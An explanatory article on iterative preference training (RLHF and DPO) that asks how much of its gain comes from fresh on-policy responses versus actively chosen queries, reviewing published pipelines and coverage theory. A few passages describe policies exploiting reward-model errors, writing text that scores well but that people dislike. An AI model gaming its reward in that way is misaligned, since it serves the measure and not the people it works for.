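# Fresh responses or well-chosen queries: where the gains of iterative RLHF come from

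## Preference training in rounds, and how to separate its two effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to the same request is better. It normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers written by people. Developers can carry out RLHF once, on a fixed collection of judgements, or in rounds, gathering new judgements as the model changes. Training in rounds usually works better, and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that many reports have found it does so by a large margin.

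A new round can make two changes at once. Developers can compare responses from the current model instead of an older one, and they can choose the comparisons they expect to learn most from instead of picking them at random. If people are to judge the fresh responses, labelling has to continue alongside training. Choosing comparisons well requires some estimate of what remains uncertain given the existing labels. A developer deciding where to spend money would want to know how much of the gain comes from each change.

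### How comparisons become a trained model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as an example of a goal that users have but no one can state as an optimisation target. People can still tell which of two answers they prefer, and they often find that much easier than writing an ideal answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised training on human comparisons, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one.

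The language model first generates two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and write it as $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability it gives to each possible response $y$. A labeller then decides which response is better, and this judgement is a *preference label*. Human labels are expensive, so many experiments use a scoring model or another language model as the labeller instead.

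To turn labels into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a labeller prefers one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only reveal differences in score.

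A *reward model* estimates these hidden scores. It is usually a copy of the language model whose output layer now produces a single number. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. The developers then train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

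$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model before RLHF. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Further away, the policy can produce strange text that scores well but that people dislike. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts their probabilities in small, bounded steps.

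*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that does without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

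The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss that acts on the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

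The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ works as an implicit reward. If training starts from the reference policy, every implicit reward is initially zero, and the loss falls as the policy widens the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses.

### Repeating the loop

DPO in its original form is *offline training*, meaning all the labels exist before training begins. During training, the policy moves away from the models that wrote the responses in the dataset, and it can move far. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work in which the ratio between the trained and starting policies' probabilities averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Labels on the starting model's responses give little guidance to a policy that has moved that far.

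Iterative DPO renews the data. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, formalised the loop, and *RLHF Workflow* follows the same outline:

1. Train the policy on all the labels collected so far.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy, or from two variants of it.
3. Obtain a preference label for each pair.
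4. Add the new pairs to the dataset and go back to step 1.

Responses from the current policy, or a slightly older one, are called *on-policy data*. When rounds are so short that the responses change at nearly every update, researchers usually call the training *online*.

Pipelines differ in which model they use as the reference and which weights they start each round from. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout. A concurrent method resets the reference to the previous round's policy, which Xiong and colleagues argue comes close to optimising the reward with no penalty. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, return the weights to their starting values every round and retrain on all the data collected so far, while other methods continue from the latest weights.

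The word "online" also covers two different things. *Fresh samples* are new responses from the current policy, and *fresh labels* are new judgements on such responses. PPO has always used fresh samples, because the policy generates new text at every step, but a reward model fitted to old labels scores them. Iterative DPO can work the same way, with an old reward model in step 3. Dong and colleagues cite experiments in which this beat offline training even though the reward model had learned from the same offline dataset, so it added no outside information about preferences. They conjecture that a model which only has to distinguish better responses from worse ones generalises more widely than a policy which has to write the better response.

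Fresh labels, unlike fresh samples, can correct the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now produces, including those that exploit the reward model's errors. Christiano and colleagues already gave this as a reason for collecting feedback during training.

### Choosing what to label

A policy can generate far more pairs than anyone can afford to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that a learner in this position has two levers, since it influences which data exist and also decides which of them get labels. For the second, it needs an *acquisition function*, a rule $A_t$ that scores each candidate query $q$ by its expected usefulness at time $t$. The top-scoring query in the pool of candidates $\mathcal{C}_t$ goes to the labeller:

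$$q_{t+1}=\arg\max_{q\in\mathcal{C}_t}A_t(q).$$

The natural yardstick is a *random baseline*, which draws queries uniformly from the same candidates and spends the same number of labels.

One simple score measures disagreement among several reward models. Each model predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the score is the variance of these predictions. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, called it a crude approximation, and found that it impaired performance on some tasks. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a more elaborate version. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a shared reward model predicts the outcome for each pair, and the pair with the greatest variance goes to the labeller.

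Some invented numbers show what the score picks out. Suppose four reward models give these probabilities that the first response wins:

| Pair | Predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |

The rule chooses pair B, where a label would show some of the models to be wrong. On pair A, the models agree that either response is about equally likely to win. A rule based on the average entropy of the predictions would still choose A. The 2023 survey criticises such rules because they favour comparisons where the labeller's answer is random, which more labels cannot change, and those that people find hardest. Pair C is a poor choice for a different reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that under Bradley-Terry with a linear reward, the information in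 a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first response wins. That factor is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.02 for pair C. The two responses must also differ in the features that the reward model uses, or it learns nothing from the label.

Researchers disagree about the right score. Muldrew and colleagues prefer pairs with a *large* gap in implicit reward, where the model's prediction is most confident. They reason that a confident prediction that turns out wrong produces a large DPO update. "Active selection" is therefore a family of rules, some of which would rank the same queries in opposite orders, so the failure of one rule is weak evidence against the others.

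Selection can happen at three points, and Muldrew and colleagues' method uses two of them. It first chooses the prompts where the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over several samples. Among those prompts, it then chooses response pairs by their reward gap.

The remaining choice is which labeller to ask. A common model multiplies the score gap by a reliability $\lambda_j$ for labeller $j$, so the chance of preferring $y_1$ is $\sigma\big(\lambda_j[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$. With a gap of 1, a labeller with $\lambda_j=2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\lambda_j=0.2$ only 55%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the labeller together and let reliability vary with the subject of the prompt. Of the six earlier works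 in their comparison table, three choose only comparisons and three choose only labellers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds the choice of whether a person or a language model should give the label.

The choice of labeller can affect results even when the queries stay the same. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) found that choosing a particular labeller earned more reward on a recommendation task than taking one at random. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) used four simulated labellers on control tasks and found that sending queries to the most reliable one clearly beat assigning them at random, while a rule for picking queries by similarity did harm on one task. A test of query selection should therefore assign labellers the same way in both arms.

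### Two factors, four cells

The standard way to separate two causes is to vary each while holding the other constant. Here the responses can be old (from the starting policy or some earlier model) or current, and the selection can be random or active, which makes four training runs. The usual outcome measure is a *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to a fixed comparison model's. The win rates in this table are invented, and each cell uses the same number of labels.

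| | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses | 55% | 58% |
| Current responses | 65% | 66% |

The *freshness effect* is the change from replacing old responses with current ones while keeping the selection rule the same. It is 65 − 55 = 10 points under random selection and 66 − 58 = 8 points under active selection. The *selection effect* is the change from switching from random to active selection while keeping the source of the responses the same. It is 58 − 55 = 3 points with old responses and 66 − 65 = 1 point with current ones.

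The two factors interact, so neither effect is a single number. The interaction is the result with both changes, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither: 66 − 65 − 58 + 55 = −2. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of how different inputs contribute to a robot policy's success, uses the same arithmetic and interprets a positive value as consistent with complementarity and a negative one as consistent with redundancy or suppression. Redundancy would make sense here if the current policy's responses already contained many of the comparisons that an active rule would select. A positive value is just as conceivable, because an acquisition function can do little with a stale pool that has few useful pairs, and might help only once the policy supplies better candidates.

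The total gain is 11 points, from 55 to 66, but selection's share of it depends on which change is added first. Adding freshness first raises the score to 65, which leaves 1 point for selection. If selection comes first, it raises the score to 58, a gain of 3 points, and freshness adds the other 8. Both breakdowns add up to 11, and their estimates for selection differ by 2 points, the size of the interaction.

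Finance has the same problem when analysts explain a change in a forecast or a portfolio. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that switching the inputs in any order accounts for the whole gap, but the order determines which input is credited with the interaction. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) has a two-factor example in which the factor added first gets all the credit. Both papers use the Shapley value, an average over all the orders, which in the example above gives freshness 9 points and selection 2. That is a fair convention for dividing credit, but no one trains a model in the averaged condition. The separate cells are more useful for a practical decision. They show that active selection would add 1 point for a team that already samples from its current policy and 3 points for a team that has only an archive of old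 responses.

In the current-response row, the two arms share the same candidates only in the first round. After that, the labels collected under each selection rule have produced different policies, which write different responses. A measured selection effect then includes these differences, because the experimenter holds fixed only the procedure for producing responses.

Some methods also fit neither factor well. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the term "passive exploration" for online sampling with no mechanism to encourage novelty, which corresponds to the cell with current responses and random selection. It instead proposes encouraging the policy to produce diverse and novel responses, which changes the pool of current responses before any are selected for labeling.

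Detecting small effects also requires a large test. A win rate near 65%, measured with 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The standard error is about 2 points for the difference between two independent cells and about 3 for the interaction, which combines four cells. An experiment of that size could not distinguish the selection effect of 1 point or the interaction of −2 from noise, even before counting the variation between training runs. Using the same test prompts in every cell reduces the noise somewhat.

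### Why an active online method and an offline baseline are not enough

Suppose a paper reports only two cells of the table, 55% for old responses with random selection and 66% for current responses with active selection. The 11-point gain doesn't show how much active selection contributed. If current responses with random selection would score 56%, active selection added 10 points to the gain from using current responses, but it added nothing if they would score 66%. The two reported results give only one difference, which isn't enough to estimate the design's three unknowns, the two effects and their interaction.

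In the headline result of Asghari and colleagues, an active online method with fewer than 20,000 labels matched an offline method trained on 200,000. That comparison changes both the freshness of the responses and the way queries are selected. They also ran two algorithms between these extremes. "Periodic" RLHF renews the responses every 400 batches of 64 prompts, while online RLHF renews them after every batch and queries a random two of the 16 responses. Their results therefore show the effect of fresher responses, followed by the effect of adding active selection. They did not test active selection with old responses, so its effect there, and hence the interaction between freshness and selection, remains unknown.

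The algorithms in that comparison also differ in other ways. The online algorithm adds a small positive constant (an "affirmative nudge") to each training signal, without which performance collapsed after some number of batches. The offline algorithm has no such term. The active version replaces a linear reward output with a larger network and an ensemble, although Asghari and colleagues report that a larger network alone did not help the other algorithms. They also developed and tuned each algorithm separately by trial and error. Their offline algorithm already trains on fresh samples, since its policy keeps generating new responses for a fixed reward model to score. Moving from offline to online in this experiment therefore mainly adds fresh *labels*, whereas in a DPO experiment it would usually add fresh samples too.

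In each round, *ActiveDPO* (2025) both regenerates the responses and chooses among them by uncertainty. Comparing it with DPO on a fixed dataset would measure only the combined effect. To measure the effect of selection, it should be compared with random selection from equally fresh responses, which is the baseline Muldrew and colleagues use. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of baseline and specifies that the prompt pool, the initial model, on-policy generation and the budget for labels and training are held constant.

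Even without active selection, a comparison of early and late rounds can mix freshness with several other changes:

- The number of labels grows. If every round adds an equal batch, the third-round policy has trained on three times as many labels as the first. A fair offline arm gets the same total, all of it on old responses.
- The prompts may be new. An acquisition function that chooses prompts also shifts the mix of topics, which could help or hurt on a test set with a different mix.
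- Developers often retune hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the KL price $\beta$ or the number of passes over the data. Whether the reference policy stays put belongs here too.
- The labeller may change. A project that gathers human judgements over a long period, as Meta did in weekly batches for Llama 2, can end up with different people or different instructions. Experiments that start from a human-labelled dataset and use an AI judge for later rounds change the standard of judgement along with the age of the responses, and if that same judge also computes the win rate, the later rounds have trained on the examiner's own taste.

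## What published training pipelines show

Dong and colleagues argue that training in rounds works, citing two industrial projects, one at Anthropic in 2022 and one at Meta in 2023. Both projects collected preference labels on new responses roughly every week. Their gains came without an acquisition function, which calculates which comparisons would be most informative. How much of the gain came from fresh responses depends on what else changed between rounds.

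### Anthropic's weekly cycle

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models of 52 billion parameters. At every turn the crowdworker saw two responses, picked the more helpful one and carried on from there. The project gathered these comparisons in three stages:

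| Stage | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 attempts | 52,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 |

Bai and colleagues added the online stage to address a weakness in the reward model. They had split their earlier data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained policies against the first. The two reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that the first model's scores were higher than the second's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data, which a stronger policy could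 supply.

Bai et al. (2022) trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy on the mixture, and repeated the process. Because RLHF tends to narrow the range of things a policy writes, they had crowdworkers compare responses from several snapshots at once to keep the data varied. The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base stage, 70% from the rejection sampling stage and 67% from the online stage.

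Crowdworkers then compared the finished models, and Bai and colleagues converted their choices to Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The online model clearly beat a model trained on the first two stages alone. Bai and colleagues caution against trusting that result because the online model also had about 20% more data and better settings, including a reward model that could process 2,048 tokens of conversation instead of 1,024.

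Their follow-up experiment addressed both. One run used only base data, about 44,000 comparisons. The other used the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Each run trained a reward model and then a 52-billion-parameter policy, for helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred those trained on the mixture.

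Neither the extra data nor the better settings can explain this second result. But a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, where the starting model still wrote the responses and a reward model filtered them, so comparing base data with the mixture only roughly compares old responses with current ones. Without a run on base and rejection-sampling data alone, nobody can tell how much the RLHF policies' own responses added. The online third came from a series of earlier policies, so the experiment could also understate the effect of fully current data.

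The conversations also changed as the models improved, because crowdworkers wrote their messages in reply to the model they were talking to. Each run then drew its reinforcement learning prompts from its own comparisons. Bai and colleagues also warn that their pool of crowdworkers shifted over the project and that its quality probably improved, so later labels might be better for reasons unrelated to the age of the responses. The experiment is good evidence that a label from the later stages was worth more than one from the base stage, but weaker evidence about why.

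### Fourteen batches at Meta

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger effort. Meta's annotators produced 14 weekly batches of comparisons for the Llama 2-Chat models. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091. As the data came in, Meta trained better reward models and five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Meta says it renewed the data because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy's responses shift away from those the reward model was trained on. Before each new round of tuning, Meta therefore collected labels on responses from the latest policy. The 70-billion-parameter policy then wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy was trained to imitate it. Meta used only this method up to V4, and after that added PPO on top. The smaller models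 learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's best responses instead of their own, so their data were new in each round but not on-policy.

For Llama 2, Meta built variety into the comparisons by hand. Annotators wrote the prompts, starting with fairly simple ones and moving on to more complex ones, and Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. The two responses in each comparison came from different variants of the model, at varying temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). When a new version was ready, Meta sampled from both it and its predecessor in the next round of labelling, which added some diversity and also let Meta compare the two. All these choices affect which comparisons exist, but none relies on an estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn. In the two-by-two design, Llama 2 belongs in the row for current responses,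 but its selection was neither random nor active.

As the policy improved, annotators found it harder to choose between responses. The share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches, while the share with a strong preference fell. Reward models also do badly on such pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator called one response significantly better, but 54.7% when the annotator saw almost no difference. Bai and colleagues had dealt with part of this problem by discarding the comparisons with the weakest stated preference, but they had already paid for them.

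The growing share of near-ties suggests that randomly chosen fresh pairs become less useful as training goes on. An acquisition function might help more in late rounds, because it could select pairs that still differ in some way the reward model has not learned. An entropy-based rule could instead select the near-ties. Meta reports no comparison of selection rules that would show which happens.

The newest data alone were also not enough. Up to V3, each version trained only on responses from the version before it, and V3, trained only on V2's responses, was worse than earlier versions at some things, such as composing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added back the best responses from all the earlier versions, and Touvron and colleagues report a considerable improvement. They give no figures, but the result is a reason for caution about discarding old responses each time new ones arrive.

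The measured progress from version to version depends on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored the policy above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters found the two about equally helpful, with the 70-billion-parameter model winning 36% of comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%.

The number of labels is an obvious alternative to freshness as an explanation for the improvement, whatever its true size. Reward-model accuracy rose as Meta added each week's data, and it had not levelled off with the data available. The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons. Over the same period, Meta was hiring more annotators, the existing ones were getting more practised, the prompts were getting harder, and the training algorithm changed near the end.

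### An open recipe in three rounds

Dong and colleagues wanted a recipe that people outside the large companies could reproduce, so a reward model did the labelling instead of people. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and then ran three rounds of iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts in each. These are their results on three tests of conversation quality, all of which use a language model as the judge:

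| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% | 8.17 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 31.3% | 29.1% | 8.46 |

The three rounds together added 21.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, an average of 7 per round. Dong and colleagues plot each round's score but give numbers only for the final model.

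The 8.8-point difference between offline and iterative DPO does not isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the two runs also differed in their prompts, in who wrote and who judged the responses, and in the amount of training. The offline run made one pass through a separate dataset, Nectar, while the iterative run made two passes over its accumulated data in each round.

The iterative run also selected its training pairs. For each prompt, the policy generated half of its responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst became the training pair. Dong and colleagues dropped the pair if the two were identical. They justify this way of choosing pairs as a form of exploration, because it makes the two responses as different as possible while keeping both close to what the current policy would generate.

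This rule selects pairs after the reward model has scored every response, so it doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, whereas Muldrew and colleagues' reward-gap rule picks pairs before anyone labels them. It still determines which comparisons the policy is trained on. The result in the table's last row combines current responses with selection by reward gap. Separating their effects would take another run with the same three rounds and reward model, but with two random responses for each prompt.

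The extra runs that Dong and colleagues report changed the scoring instead. Their main iterative model scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training with a different reward model, UltraRM-13B, lowered this to 20.7%, below the offline baseline. Penalizing long responses raised it to 38.1% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 29.1% to 22.1%. With a different configuration of the GPT-4 judge, the main model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 37.2%. These shifts of 6 to 11 points are about as big as the 8.8-point gap between offline and iterative training, so a comparison that doesn't hold the scoring constant gives little evidence about freshness.

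### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

More recent reports differ on whether preference data should come from the current policy. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small open-weight models from Mistral, supports this approach. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The DPO loss then weights the responses by those probabilities instead of treating one as the winner. This is online training with fresh samples, but the report mentions no new human labels during the process.

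Mistral's developers say this method aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO, but they give no figures for the comparison with offline DPO. They do plot the effect of adding the stage to their reasoning models. The 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter version showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, though it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

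Mistral's developers also report that online training helped with responses that loop and never end. A dataset written by other models is unlikely to contain the policy's own loops, so offline training has little chance to penalise them, whereas online training uses responses the policy writes, loops included. The developers also added a rule that any looping response automatically loses the comparison, so part of the improvement comes from the labelling. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on an image-and-text model, describes a similar online method and gives the mismatch between fixed data and the policy's own responses as the reason for using it. The model's developers report that the share of endless responses fell to 3.8% after this stage.

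*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the opposite approach. The preference data for its reasoning models contain no responses from the policy. For each prompt, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. This is based on *delta learning*, the idea that a model learns from a pair mainly through the gap in quality between the two responses. The Olmo developers had found that training their model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse, but the same responses became useful again when each was paired with a poor one.

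DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, from 67.8 to 75.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 43.9 to 50.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Scores fell by two points on MATH, another mathematics test, and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Stale, off-policy data can evidently still improve a capable model. The developers do not report what the same number of pairs from Olmo's own policy would have achieved, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from fresh responses.

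Other teams have had mixed results with the recipe. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pairs generated by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed when used to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to recognise incidental features of the two generators instead of quality, which is harder when the responses come from a wider set of models.

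*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, a problem the team had not seen with a conventional model. After the team switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the subnetworks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. The dataset was the same, so whether those off-policy data appeared to help or harm the model depended on a single training setting.

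*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods need a judge available throughout training, which raises compute and labelling costs. A cheaper compromise is to generate one batch of responses from the policy before training starts and mix it into an existing off-policy dataset.

These reports contain much less about choosing queries. *Ministral 3* describes no rule for picking which preference pairs to score. The Olmo developers filtered prompts by topic and chose the mix of prompt sources by experiment, but they did not score individual comparisons for expected information. The closest thing to active selection in *Olmo 3* is in its later reinforcement-learning stage, where the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. If all the rewards in a group are identical, there is nothing to learn, so the developers replace that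 group with another. They call this replacement "active sampling". It avoids wasted training updates, but it saves no labels because it happens after the responses are scored.

Labelling costs probably explain much of this omission. An acquisition function is most valuable when labels are expensive. When a reward model or an automatic checker provides the labels, a developer can usually score everything and discard the useless cases afterwards.

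### What before-and-after records can attribute

Anthropic and Meta improved their models over several rounds without an acquisition function. Mistral's developers report that online training beat offline training, and they don't mention using an acquisition function. Iterative training can therefore produce gains without active selection. How much active selection would have added is unknown, because none of these projects compared it with random selection on the same current responses.

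It is also hard to draw conclusions from the recipes that companies choose to publish, because a technical report usually describes the method behind the released model. If a report doesn't mention an acquisition function, the team may have tried one and abandoned it, or may never have tried one.

The evidence for freshness is better, mostly because Bai and colleagues' follow-up held the number of labels and the training settings constant. But their newer responses were also better, with quality, as scored by their final reward model, rising from the base stage to rejection sampling and again to the online stage. The mixed run may have won because it contained more good answers, whichever model wrote them. The Olmo 3 pairs show that a policy can learn from good answers it did not write. Training offline on shuffled data from an online run could test this explanation, because it keeps the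 responses but breaks the link between each response and the policy being trained when it was sampled.

Anthropic's data might allow a sharper test. In the last phase of the project, crowdworkers often talked to several policy snapshots during the same weeks. Researchers could group those comparisons by the age of the snapshot and train reward models on equal numbers from each group. The groups would then differ in the age of the responses but have roughly the same crowdworkers and collection times.

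## What theory predicts about each effect

Anthropic's later labels may have been more useful because the responses came from models closer to the policy being trained. Most theory about training in rounds concerns this explanation and relies on *coverage*, which is how well a dataset represents the responses another policy would write. The theory behind choosing queries is largely separate and concerns how many labels a learner needs.

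### What a fixed dataset must contain

Suppose the reference policy wrote every response in a preference dataset. The dataset has *global coverage* if no policy makes any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference policy does:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs this condition. Without it, a policy can fit the dataset closely and still do arbitrarily badly on the penalised objective. When the condition holds, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses.

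Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference policy generates only the first two. Suppose it generates each half the time, people like them equally, and $\beta=1$. If another policy generates each of them 45% of the time, both implicit rewards drop by about 0.1, but the gap between them is still zero, so the DPO loss is the same as for the best policy. The remaining 10% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. Because the reference policy never generates that response, the KL divergence is infinite.

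PPO avoids this failure because it samples from the current policy. If the policy starts generating the third response, that response appears in the samples and the KL term penalises it. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20. The dataset then has to cover only policies within that limit, and the error bound keeps its form with a constant that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. The constant can still be very large, because a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a huge probability ratio on an individual response.

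The result applies only to fresh samples, since both methods in the comparison learn from the same old labels. Song and colleagues leave the analysis of new labels to future work.

They also tested the idea with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh samples that nobody labels or scores. On a summarisation task with GPT-4 as judge, the average win rate over three runs rose from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's gain is less than twice the standard deviation between runs. Some of the benefit of fresh samples may therefore require no new information about preferences, although HyPO's win rates remained below those reported for PPO.

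### What fresh labels can add

Xiong and colleagues analyse fresh labels under the stronger assumptions that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. A comparison then gives information about $\theta$ only along $z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix $\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, shows which directions past comparisons have covered.

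For a fixed dataset, they study a *pessimistic* learner, which marks down its reward estimates where data are thin. Its shortfall against any target policy $\pi$ is at most

$$2c\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

Here $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the target policy's responses, $\nu$ is usually the same average for the reference policy, and $c$ depends on $d$ and the range of rewards. The bound is small if the dataset contains many pairs that differ in the way the target policy differs from the reference. This condition is much weaker than global coverage because the data only need to cover one policy. But that is the policy the developers hope to reach, and they don't yet know what its responses look like.

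Training in rounds helps with coverage. In one version of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, each new pair has one response from the current policy and one from the reference. As the current policy approaches the best one, the difference between the two responses becomes more like the difference between the best policy's responses and the reference's, and the bound shrinks. Xiong and colleagues make this argument qualitatively. The explicit rate they prove ignores the coverage from the new data and still assumes that the original dataset partly covers the best policy. The theory therefore predicts that fresh responses should help, but not by how much.

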